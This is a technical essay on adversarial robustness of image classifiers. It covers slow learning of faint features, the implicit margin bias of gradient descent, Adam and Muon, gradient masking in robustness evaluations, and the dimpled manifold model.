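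## Low-variance directions: robustness after very long training

SGD never changes the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image. If the pixel varies faintly and its variation helps to tell the classes apart, SGD trains those weights, but slowly. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that this slowness is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, because ordinary training stops before the network has learned to use the faint features. If they are right, training for much longer, or using an optimiser that corrects for the difference in scale between features, should make a network more robust even without training on attacked images.

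Haldar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and usually gives the right answer, but small birds and large insects overlap. The presence of a beak varies little and separates the two classes completely. They call high-variance directions like wing length on-manifold and low-variance ones like the beak off-manifold. The problem here is that training has not yet put weight on the off-manifold directions, whereas in their earlier paper on the dimension gap, the problem was the weight that training does put on them.

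### Why gradient descent is slow along faint features

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½he², where e is the weight's distance from its best value and h is the curvature. The gradient is he, so a step of size η changes the error to

e ← (1 − ηh)e.

If ηh is greater than 2, the error grows with every step. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the step size for all directions.

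In logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weight on a feature x is the average of p(1 − p)x², where p is the predicted probability of class +1. Curvature is therefore proportional to the square of the feature's typical size. The size is squared because a small feature produces a small gradient, and a given change in its weight also has little effect on the output.

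Suppose wing length has standard deviation σ∥ = 1 and the beak feature has σ⊥ = 0.1. Without the common factor p(1 − p), the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. With step size η = 0.05, each step multiplies the wing error by 0.95 and the beak error by 0.9995. After 100 steps, 0.6% of the wing error and 95% of the beak error remain. The beak error takes 10,000 steps to fall to 0.7% of its initial value. A larger step size speeds up both directions but leaves a large gap between them. At η = 1, the wing error disappears in one step while the beak error shrinks by only 1% per step, and above η = 2 the wing error grows.

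Haldar and colleagues prove a general version for gradient descent. To bring the weights within a distance δ of their best values, they give step counts of order

log(initial error/δ) for the wide directions, and

(σ∥/σ⊥)² log(initial error/δ) for the narrow ones.

The paper gives these as minimum step counts, but the proof in its 2024 preprint shows only that about this many steps are enough. The difference matters because σ⊥ in the paper's model is the spread within each class. If every bird had a beak score of exactly +1 and every insect exactly −1, σ⊥ would be zero and the formula would give an infinite number of steps, yet gradient descent would learn the feature about as fast as wing length because the feature is large. Learning is slow only when the whole feature is small, including the difference between the classes. For the beak to be learned slowly, it has to be faint in the input,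 like a few slightly darker pixels in a photograph.

### Near-zero loss with an unfinished boundary

Slow learning would be easy to notice if it kept the loss high. Haldar and colleagues show why it may not. Let ν be the share of examples for which wing length is no help. A classifier that ignores the beak can do no better than guess on these, which costs log 2 ≈ 0.69 each, so its average loss stays above about

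C = ν log 2.

Above this threshold, gradient descent can reduce the loss quickly using wing length alone. Below it, further progress depends on the beak, and the number of steps grows with (σ∥/σ⊥)². If 1% of the animals overlap, C is 0.007, and most people would consider training finished at a loss that low. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence. If no animals overlap, there is no threshold, and the wide directions are enough for a robust classifier.

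A small calculation makes the effect visible. Suppose 99% of animals have typical wings, scored +1 for birds and −1 for insects, and 1% have medium wings, scored 0 in both classes. The beak feature is +0.1 for every bird and −0.1 for every insect. Logistic regression starts from zero weights with a step size of 1. It classifies every animal correctly from the first step onwards, but the boundary keeps moving:

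| Steps | Average loss | Distance to boundary, medium wings | Distance to boundary, typical wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.51 |

Over the last 99,000 steps, the loss falls by only 0.006, but the medium-winged animals end up five times as far from the boundary. If the beak feature were ten times fainter, giving these animals the same output would take about 100 times as many steps. The time also depends on how many animals overlap, because halving that number would halve the gradient that trains the beak weight late in training.

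After 1,000 steps, nearly all the classifier's weight is on wing length, so the easiest way to fool it about a medium-winged bird is to shorten the wings slightly. A network that has not finished learning a narrow direction can therefore be most sensitive to changes along a wide one.

The last column is less favourable to the argument, because the boundary moves closer to the typical animals as the beak weight grows. Longer training raises robust accuracy from 99% to 100% against an attack of size 0.05, but lowers it from 99% to zero against an attack of size 0.6. Gradient descent eventually maximises the smallest distance to the boundary, which here would leave every animal only 0.1 away. So convergence helps the examples closest to the boundary but need not raise robust accuracy at every attack size.

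### Limits of the theorems

The theorems cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks (with no ReLU between the layers), both of which have a single flat decision boundary. For the linear network, the analysis also assumes the two layers are updated in turn instead of together. The theory does not cover convolutional networks.

The proofs also assume that the weights stay within a bounded region and have a best value there, but the logistic loss has no minimum when a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. The curvature also falls as the outputs grow, because its factor p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 at an output of 0 to 0.000045 at an output of 10. With a fixed step size, late progress is therefore slower than you would expect from the variance ratio alone. Lower curvature also raises the maximum usable step size, so increasing the step size late in training could recover some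 of the lost speed.

The step-count formula doesn't apply to Adam either. In the bird example, signGD gives both weights the same value, which puts the medium-winged animals 0.071 from the boundary after one step. Gradient descent needs more than 20,000 steps to reach that distance. Adam starts the same way as signGD, but it would lose much of this advantage if the inputs were mixtures of wing length and beak, because both weights would then receive gradients of similar size. The low-variance directions of photographs are mostly mixtures of many pixels, so Adam may well be slow there too, but the theorems don't prove this.

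Haldar and colleagues also use their argument to explain why adversarial training works. Attacked copies of the training images spread the data in every direction, which raises σ⊥ relative to σ∥. In the bird example, adding variation with standard deviation 0.2 to both features would cut the squared ratio from 100 to about 21. But an attacker chooses each change deliberately rather than at random. An attack of size 0.1 on the beak feature could erase the difference between the classes, and a count of steps does not capture this effect.

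*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that overfitting during long adversarial training greatly reduces robustness on test images. The result held on four image data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Extra training therefore does not always improve robustness, although this does not contradict Haldar and colleagues, who train on unmodified images.

### Second-order methods

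If unequal curvature causes the delay, an optimiser can remove the delay by dividing the gradient by the curvature. Newton's method does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the gradients are e and 0.01e. Dividing each by its curvature gives a step of e in both directions, so one step removes both errors.

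A neural network's Hessian is far too large to invert, so Haldar and colleagues use KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). KFAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary and the other how the gradients on its outputs vary. The largest layer in their MNIST network has 1,568 inputs and 100 outputs, which gives 156,800 weights. Its full curvature matrix would have about 25 billion entries, while the two KFAC matrices have about 2.5 million in total.

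Practical second-order methods add a constant to the curvature before dividing, to avoid huge steps where the curvature is close to zero. This is called damping, and it brings back some of the slow learning in low-curvature directions. With damping of 0.1, one step removes 91% of the error where the curvature is 1 and only 9% where it is 0.01. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state more generally that Newton's method is unaffected by rescaling the weights only if there is no damping. They add that full correction is not always desirable, because curvature can help distinguish signal from noise. A low-variance direction may contain nothing that helps classification, and a second-order method would speed up learning there as well.

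No second-order method helps with a pixel that is always black, because rescaling a zero gradient leaves zero.

### Image classifiers trained for 1,000 epochs

In their 2024 preprint, Haldar and colleagues tested the idea on small convolutional networks trained on ordinary images. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format), the network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with either Adam alone or Adam plus KFAC, and attacked it with ℓ∞ PGD at every epoch. They ran each experiment ten times.

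The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and accuracy on clean test images hardly changed for most of the run. Robust accuracy kept rising at every attack size, and rose faster with KFAC. It reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST with Adam plus KFAC, for attacks of size ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Haldar and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 3.5% for an MNIST network trained on clean images and attacked at the same size. KFAC lengthened each run from 2 hours to 3.5.

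On CIFAR-10, they trained a larger convolutional network for 4,000 epochs with Adam alone, because they did not have the hardware for KFAC. Robust accuracy reached about 60% at ε = 8/255, a common attack size for this data set. They compare this with published figures of 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training, which is designed to improve robustness. If the 60% is real, very long training alone can produce higher robust accuracy than adversarial training.

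In the KFAC runs, the corrected gradient still goes through Adam, which cancels KFAC's correction wherever it only rescales each weight's gradient separately. KFAC can therefore add only a correction for directions that mix several weights. This means the experiments do not compare a pure first-order method with a pure second-order one, and they do not compare SGD with Adam either. KFAC's faster gains fit the ill-conditioning account, but they provide little evidence about how long SGD would need.

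PGD could change the images in any direction, so the rise in robust accuracy also does not show that low-variance features caused the boundary to move. Running attacks restricted to the low-variance principal components at several points in training would test this directly, as would tracking how much weight the first layer puts on those components.

### No gain with batch normalisation

When Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation to the same networks, longer training no longer improved robust accuracy on any of the three data sets. They attribute this to batch normalisation's implicit bias towards equal margins for all training points, whereas networks without it tend to maximise the smallest margin.

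This result doesn't follow from ill-conditioning. Batch normalisation should reduce differences in scale for the layers above it, so one might expect it to help at least a little if slow learning of faint features were the whole problem. Haldar and colleagues therefore need a separate explanation based on margins, and they describe the finding as auxiliary in the 2026 abstract.

### Did the attacks fail?

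A more serious doubt is whether the networks became robust at all. Long training might move the boundary away from the data, but it also makes the network more confident, and high confidence can cause gradient masking.

The experiments used cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. A network with ten classes produces ten raw scores, called logits, and converts them to probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, and with respect to any other logit it is that other class's probability. In the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. The gradient for that logit is then zero, so PGD chooses its steps only to raise the competing logits. At a lead of roughly 90 to 100, the other probabilities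 also round to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes this failure and proposes a loss that avoids it, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image of class y with logits z, it is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so an attack that uses it works equally well on confident and unconfident networks. The same paper introduced AutoAttack, now a standard test. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) lists AutoAttack's four component attacks: two PGD variants with adaptive step sizes, one using cross-entropy and one using DLR, as well as FAB and Square.

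The failure also occurs in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that a simple convolutional network and a ResNet-20 trained on voting data often assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one of the two classes. Rounding made the gradients on the attacked images zero, and a modified DLR loss solved the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) traced the apparent robustness of one defence to its weighting of the cross-entropy, a problem that became visible only when the attack rescaled the logits. Chen (2024) reports that TRADES, an adversarial training method, sometimes produces networks with much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack.

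Gradient masking is likely in the long runs of Haldar and colleagues. After the loss reached almost zero at epoch 10, the outputs had another 990 epochs to grow, and Adam's default settings include no weight decay to limit this growth. Growing confidence would make measured robustness rise gradually while clean accuracy stayed the same. KFAC would speed up this rise if it makes the outputs grow faster. Batch normalisation would slow it down, because it cancels the effect of weight growth in the layers it follows and so leaves fewer ways for the logits to grow. All three main findings are therefore compatible with gradient masking, at least in direction.

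The attack was also weak on CIFAR-10. According to the preprint, PGD moved each pixel by 2/255 per step and took ε × 255/2 steps, rounded down. For ε = 8/255 that is only four steps, with one restart. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range only if every step goes in the same direction. If the attack started at a random point in the range, as PGD usually does, many pixels could not reach the far edge, and the average change in the most harmful direction could be at most three quarters of ε. On MNIST, the same formula gives 38 steps for ε = 0.3, so this weakness is less of a concern there.

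Some of the increase may still be real, as it is for the medium-winged animals in the bird example. But 60% on CIFAR-10 would exceed the adversarially trained network by 13 points, and four steps of PGD on cross-entropy are not enough evidence for a lead that large. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a test of these networks with stronger attacks.

Several inexpensive checks could narrow the doubt:

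- Divide all the logits by a constant before the attack. This changes no prediction, but it restores the gradients that rounding removed.
- Run PGD for 100 steps or more with the DLR loss and several restarts.
- Attack the MNIST network at ε = 0.5. At this size an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. A higher score would show that the attack is failing.

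AutoAttack would be a better test than PGD, but passing it would not prove that a model is robust. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2025) placed a small trainable network in front of an existing classifier and trained the combination for about one epoch with a small step size. The resulting model was unusually resistant to gradient attacks, although it was fully differentiable. On CIFAR-10, a randomised ensemble of such models built on an adversarially trained classifier had 90.8% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack, but 18.2% under an attack adapted to the ensemble.

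### A parallel result on delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found a similar rise in measured robustness in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, and called it delayed robustness. The name comes from grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation began to gain accuracy under PGD attack after about 10,000 steps, and this accuracy nearly matched its clean accuracy after 200,000. A four-layer fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to gain robustness after about 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, adding batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed the gain.

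Humayun and colleagues attribute this late robustness to movement of the borders between the network's linear regions, not to slow learning of faint features. They estimated how many borders pass close to a given image. The number rose while the network was fitting the training set and later fell, as the borders moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. The network therefore became closer to a single linear function around each image. They argue that batch normalisation interferes with this migration because it keeps the borders close to the training data. They have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

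It is unclear how much this supports Haldar and colleagues' robustness claim. Humayun and colleagues found that the network's slope was greatest near the decision boundary. A function that is flat around the data and steep further out can be robust, but its gradients near the data can also give an attack little information about where the boundary is. Outside MNIST, Humayun and colleagues used ten PGD steps of size 0.0156, so a pixel could move by at most 0.156, which is less than the two largest attack sizes they list, 0.16 and 0.20.

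The MNIST result is harder to explain by gradient masking, because the experiment used 100 PGD steps and a weight decay of 0.01, which may have limited the growth of the outputs. However, weight decay also shrinks the initial weights that remain on pixels that are black in every training image, and there are more such pixels with only 1,000 training digits than with the full data set. This shrinkage could make the network more robust late in training even if it does not get better at learning faint features.

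Humayun and colleagues used Adam throughout and leave SGD for later work. The theorem about slow convergence concerns gradient descent, but both sets of long-training experiments used Adam, so the case the theorem describes has not been tested on images.

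## The limit of long training: which margin SGD, Adam and Muon maximise

For some models, theorists can work out which boundary training would approach if it never stopped. SGD, Adam and Muon approach different boundaries because each limits the size of its steps in a different norm.

### Why the weights keep growing

If a linear classifier already has every training point on the correct side, doubling its weights doubles every output without moving the boundary. This lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights can minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) by showing that the dot product of any separating weight vector with the loss gradient is a sum of negative terms, one for each example. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights. With a small enough fixed step size, gradient descent brings the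 loss towards zero, and the weight vector grows without limit.

Only the direction of the weight vector affects the predicted classes. On the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from the earlier example, weights along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) all classify both points correctly, and scaling up any of them would bring the loss to zero. The direction that training approaches therefore depends on the update rule.

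### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 margin

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, meaning the largest ℓ2 distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The result holds for any starting weights.

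The limit depends on the exponential tail of the loss, which makes an example with output yN(x) = m contribute to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have outputs of 5 and 10, the first contributes about 148 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, affect the direction of the weights. The weights become a positive combination of these points, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier. The weights grow logarithmically, as in the earlier network with one training example, because each step adds less as the outputs grow.

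For almost all data sets, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps. A run that reaches some error after 1,000 steps needs about a million steps to halve it and a trillion to halve it again.

The frozen initial weights off the training span are part of ρ(t), so they do not affect the limit. A pixel that is white in every image acts as a bias and does affect the limit. As Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², where b is the bias, whereas a standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. The resulting margin is a distance to the boundary that includes changes to the white pixel.

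In their experiments, momentum and random batches did not change the limit. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) note in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that Nacson and colleagues later proved the same limit for SGD at any batch size.

### Networks can stop at a worse solution

Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has L = 2 if both layers train. The margin problem for such a network is to minimise

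½‖θ‖² subject to yN(x) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights. Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent, once it has fitted the data, approaches the direction of a stationary point of this problem. A stationary point satisfies the conditions that a best solution has to satisfy (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions), but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

For example, take two training points of class +1, each of length 1 and about 96 degrees apart, so that their dot product is −0.1. Suppose two hidden units with positive output weights start active on one point each. Each unit receives gradients only from its own point, and these gradients push it further from being active on the other. The units therefore stay separate, and the smallest value of ½‖θ‖² they can reach is 2. With a single unit active on both points, the smallest value would be 1.49. So the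 initial weights can determine which limit a network approaches, even though their size becomes negligible.

### Adam and the ℓ∞ margin

Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that, for linear classifiers, Adam instead maximises the ℓ∞ margin. This is the smallest value of y(w·x) on the training set divided by the largest absolute weight. On the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), weights of (1, 1) give the maximum ℓ∞ margin, 3, while weights of (2, 1) give 2.5.

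The argument is simplest for signGD with small steps. Let S be the sum of all step sizes so far, and γ the largest possible ℓ∞ margin. A step of size η changes each weight by at most η, so no weight can grow beyond about S. Each step also lowers the loss by about η times the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates, and for an exponential loss this sum is at least γ times the loss. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−γS), so the output on every training example grows to at least about γS. Dividing by the largest weight, which is at most about S, gives a margin of about γ. The proof for Adam must also show that the running averages follow the gradient closely enough for the same reasoning to work.

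Zhang and colleagues assume that:

- Adam uses the full training set at every step, with β₁ no larger than β₂,
- the learning rate decreases to zero, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite,
- the stability constant ε is zero,
- no coordinate of the initial gradient is zero.

The last assumption excludes a pixel that is black in every image, for which Adam without ε would divide zero by zero.

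When Adam's learning rate falls like t^(−a), the gap to the maximum ℓ∞ margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. At a = 1/2, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. These rates are far faster than gradient descent's logarithmic rate, because Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient. At a = 1, however, Adam's rate is also logarithmic.

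Setting ε to zero changes the theoretical limit. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that Adam with a fixed positive ε eventually approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, because the gradients become much smaller than ε and Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in a run of realistic length. They trained on 50 random points in 50 dimensions for a million steps, and Adam approached the maximum ℓ∞ margin both with ε = 10⁻⁸ and with ε = 0.

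*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) explains how both results can be right. For a learning rate that falls like t^(−1/2), Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε). But reaching a given ℓ2 margin above that of any ℓ∞-optimal classifier takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. By the time the updates change, the weight vector has a length of order log(1/ε). Turning it requires a movement of similar length, and from then on total movement grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

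In experiments with 64 points in 128 dimensions, the smallest ε was 10⁻¹¹. When the updates were within about 6% of a rescaled gradient, 83% of the gap between the two kinds of margin remained. So although a positive ε determines the eventual limit, it may have little effect on the boundary at the end of a practical run.

### A large ℓ∞ margin is not robustness to ℓ∞ attacks

The name "ℓ∞ margin" is easy to misread. It refers to the norm of the weights, while an ℓ∞ attack limits the norm of the change to the input. For a linear classifier the two are related by duality. The dual of a norm ‖·‖ is

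‖v‖⋆ = max u·v over all u with ‖u‖ = 1.

A perturbation of size r can change the score w·x by at most r times the dual norm of the weights, so the distance to the boundary is the absolute score divided by that dual norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own, so the ℓ1 distance is the absolute score divided by the largest absolute weight. Adam's limit is the linear classifier that is hardest to attack when the sum of the absolute changes to the input is limited.

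For the point (2, 1), the distances are:

| Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), limit of Adam without ε | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1), limit of gradient descent | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the three classifiers resists attacks best in a different norm. An ℓ∞ attack of size 1.6 changes the class under Adam's weights but not under gradient descent's. The weights (1, 0) resist ℓ∞ attacks best and have the largest ratio of score to ‖w‖₁. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier proofs that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises this ratio if its steps are small enough.

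The differences become much larger when many inputs are faint. Suppose the training set is one image and its negative, with opposite labels, and the image has one pixel with value 1 and 783 pixels with value 0.01. In the limit, gradient descent's weights are proportional to the pixel values, and an ℓ∞ attack must change each pixel by 0.12 to reach the boundary. With Adam's equal weights, a change of 0.011 per pixel is enough. In ℓ1 distance, Adam's boundary is farther from the image, at 8.83 compared with 1.08 for gradient descent.

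### Adam trained on one example at a time

Random batches do not change the limit of gradient descent, but they can change Adam's limit. Baek and colleagues analysed Adam without ε, trained on one example at a time in a fixed order. They constructed data on which it approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, while full-batch Adam approaches the ℓ∞ one.

In one of their data sets, the inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with label +1. All coordinates of an input have the same absolute value, so the gradient from a single example is equally large in every coordinate. Adam's running average of squared gradients is therefore the same for every weight, and dividing by its square root only rescales the whole step. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with unequally weighted examples, and its limit is the ℓ2 solution. In full-batch training, positive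 and negative coordinates from different examples partly cancel before Adam squares the gradient. The averages then differ between weights, so the division rescales each weight's step by a different amount.

Adam's batch size makes no difference on the earlier points (2, 1) and (−2, −1). On other data, single-example Adam can approach a limit that is neither of the two standard solutions. With 10 random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam's direction was closer to the ℓ2 solution than full-batch Adam's was. Baek and colleagues describe the limit when β₂ is close to 1 as maximising a margin in a norm that depends on the data.

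They also proved that Signum, which uses the sign of the gradient's running average, keeps the ℓ∞ limit at every batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. Signum is therefore a poor substitute for small-batch Adam for studying where the boundary ends up, even though Orvieto and Gower found that the two reduced the loss of language models almost equally well.

### Adam and Muon on networks

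*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the results from linear classifiers to networks. It treats gradient descent, signGD and Muon as forms of steepest descent, which takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent measures size by ℓ2 length, so its step follows the gradient. SignGD measures size by the largest change to any weight, so its step follows the gradient's signs. Muon measures size by the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value, so its step has equal singular values.

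They proved that, under their assumptions, each method approaches a stationary point of the margin problem in its own norm. For Adam this is the largest absolute weight in the network, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The theorems assume that:

- the network is homogeneous and its output changes smoothly with the weights, as with the squared ReLU, max(0, z)²,
- the steps are infinitely small,
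- the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but its sum is still infinite,
- the direction of the weights converges, and every training example has a positive margin in the limit.

The analysis of Adam also assumes that ε is zero, that the learning rate never increases and that every weight has a nonzero gradient at the start. A two-layer network with squared ReLU has L = 3, so its learning rate has to fall faster than t^(−2/3). A rate proportional to 1/t satisfies this.

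The ordinary ReLU is not smooth, because its slope jumps when a unit switches on or off. The proofs still work if every unit eventually stays on or stays off for each training example. This did not appear to happen in the ReLU networks that Gronich and Vardi trained, so the theory does not cover those runs.

The experiments nevertheless gave the same pattern for both activations. The researchers trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with ε set to a negligible 10⁻²⁰. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Signum reached the largest ℓ∞ margin, followed by Adam.

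In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, Muon's margin is directly related to an input's distance from the decision boundary. Moving an input by δ changes the output by at most ‖u‖₂ ‖W‖ ‖δ‖₂, where u contains the output weights and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer. Dividing the output by ‖u‖₂ ‖W‖ therefore gives a distance within which no ℓ2 attack can succeed. If Muon trains both layers, it tends to increase a lower bound on this distance. The actual distance to the boundary can be much larger than the bound, and a stationary point need not have the best bound.

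### Is the limit robust?

For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 limit is as robust to ℓ2 attacks on the training points as any linear classifier can be. For a ReLU network, the ℓ2 limit is not necessarily the most robust solution, because the margin is measured relative to the size of the weights in all layers, and a network with small weights can still have a boundary close to the data.

Take n training points of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with half in each class. Write aᵢ for the component of an input along training point i. Without bias terms, the two-layer ReLU network with the largest ℓ2 margin computes

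N(x) = max(0, sum of aᵢ over class +1) − max(0, sum of aᵢ over class −1).

Its output is 1 on every point of class +1. Subtracting 1/n from every component of class +1 and adding 1/n to every component of class −1 changes each of the two sums by ½, so the output falls to zero. This perturbation has length 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 points, although the nearest point of the other class is 1.41 away.

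Giving each hidden unit a bias allows a much more robust network. It has one unit per training point, which computes max(0, aᵢ − 0.5) and has an output weight with the sign of that point's label. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the class of a training point, whatever n is. But for outputs of size 1 on 100 points, half the sum of this network's squared weights and biases is at least about 224, compared with 14 for the fragile network. The fragile network is therefore the better solution to the margin problem. Smaller starting weights would not help, because the perturbation lies within the training span.

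*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that for two-layer ReLU networks, in the settings studied, every stationary point of the ℓ2 margin problem is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks exist that fit the same data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) finds the same problem for data in clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. The networks it analyses classify new data well but remain easy to attack.

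Changing the activation can make the margin problem favour separate units for each point over units shared by a class. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies a polynomial ReLU, which raises a unit's ReLU output to a power p and divides it by ‖w‖^(p−1). In the example with 100 points, half the sum of squared weights must be 2 × 50^(p/2) for a network with one unit per class, and 100 for a network with one unit per point. With the ordinary ReLU (p = 1), the shared units need only 14, so the margin problem favours them. At p = 3 they need 707, so it favours separate units. The boundary is then 0.71 from each training point, halfway to the nearest point of the other class.

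This calculation compares solutions of the margin problem. Min and Vidal instead analyse how hidden units align with the data when training starts from small weights, and they conclude that gradient descent with this activation can produce networks that are both accurate and robust. These results all concern gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi list how Adam's and Muon's limits affect adversarial robustness as an open question.

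### How far practical training stops short

Gradient descent converges at a logarithmic rate, which is too slow for most practical runs to get close to its limit. In the earlier example, 200 passes through 50,000 images took 78,200 steps. Halving the remaining error in direction would take about 6 billion steps, or more than 15 million passes.

Soudry and colleagues observed similarly slow weight growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD with momentum and no weight decay. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights rose only from 20.3 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, so the held-out loss can rise without the boundary getting worse.

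Weight decay changes the limit because it stops the weights from growing indefinitely. An L2 penalty that shrinks towards zero still leads to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, but a fixed penalty generally does not.

Adam can also remain far from its eventual limit. Fan and Szepesvári trained a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish 50 handwritten 3s from 50 6s, using full-batch Adam with a constant learning rate. They compared its ℓ2 margin with those that signGD and gradient descent reached from the same starting weights. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the network typically classified every training image correctly after 5 updates, and its updates resembled gradient descent's after about 3,000. After 100,000 updates, 70% of the gap between signGD's margin and gradient descent's remained, and even with ε = 10⁻⁴, about half remained.

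## Image classifiers: how close the boundary comes in directions off the data

Two groups of researchers have measured how far images lie from a trained network's decision boundary in particular directions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the boundary runs just off the surface on which natural images lie, so a tiny step off that surface crosses it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help separate the classes. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups searched different numbers of directions at once.

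### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues picture natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with examples of two classes scattered across it. They think a trained network's boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dents (the dimples) that take it slightly below the examples of class 1 and slightly above those of class 2. If the boundary instead cut vertically through the sheet, an image would have to move along the sheet, towards the other class, before its label changed.

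According to the model, training has two phases. In the first, the boundary moves towards the sheet. A new network's boundary is randomly oriented and may pass well above the sheet in some region. All the examples there are on the same side of it, so the network misclassifies those of class 1, and each training step pushes the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up. After a few epochs the boundary lies close to the sheet, and the second phase of training produces the dimples.

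A simple formula shows how the depth of the dimples depends on the network's slope. Suppose the output near the sheet is

N(x, z) = g(x) + az,

where x is the position on the sheet, z is the height above it, and g is positive for class 1 and negative for class 2. The boundary is then at z = −g(x)/a. If g is 1 at some example and a is 10, the boundary passes 0.1 below that example. Doubling a halves the depth.

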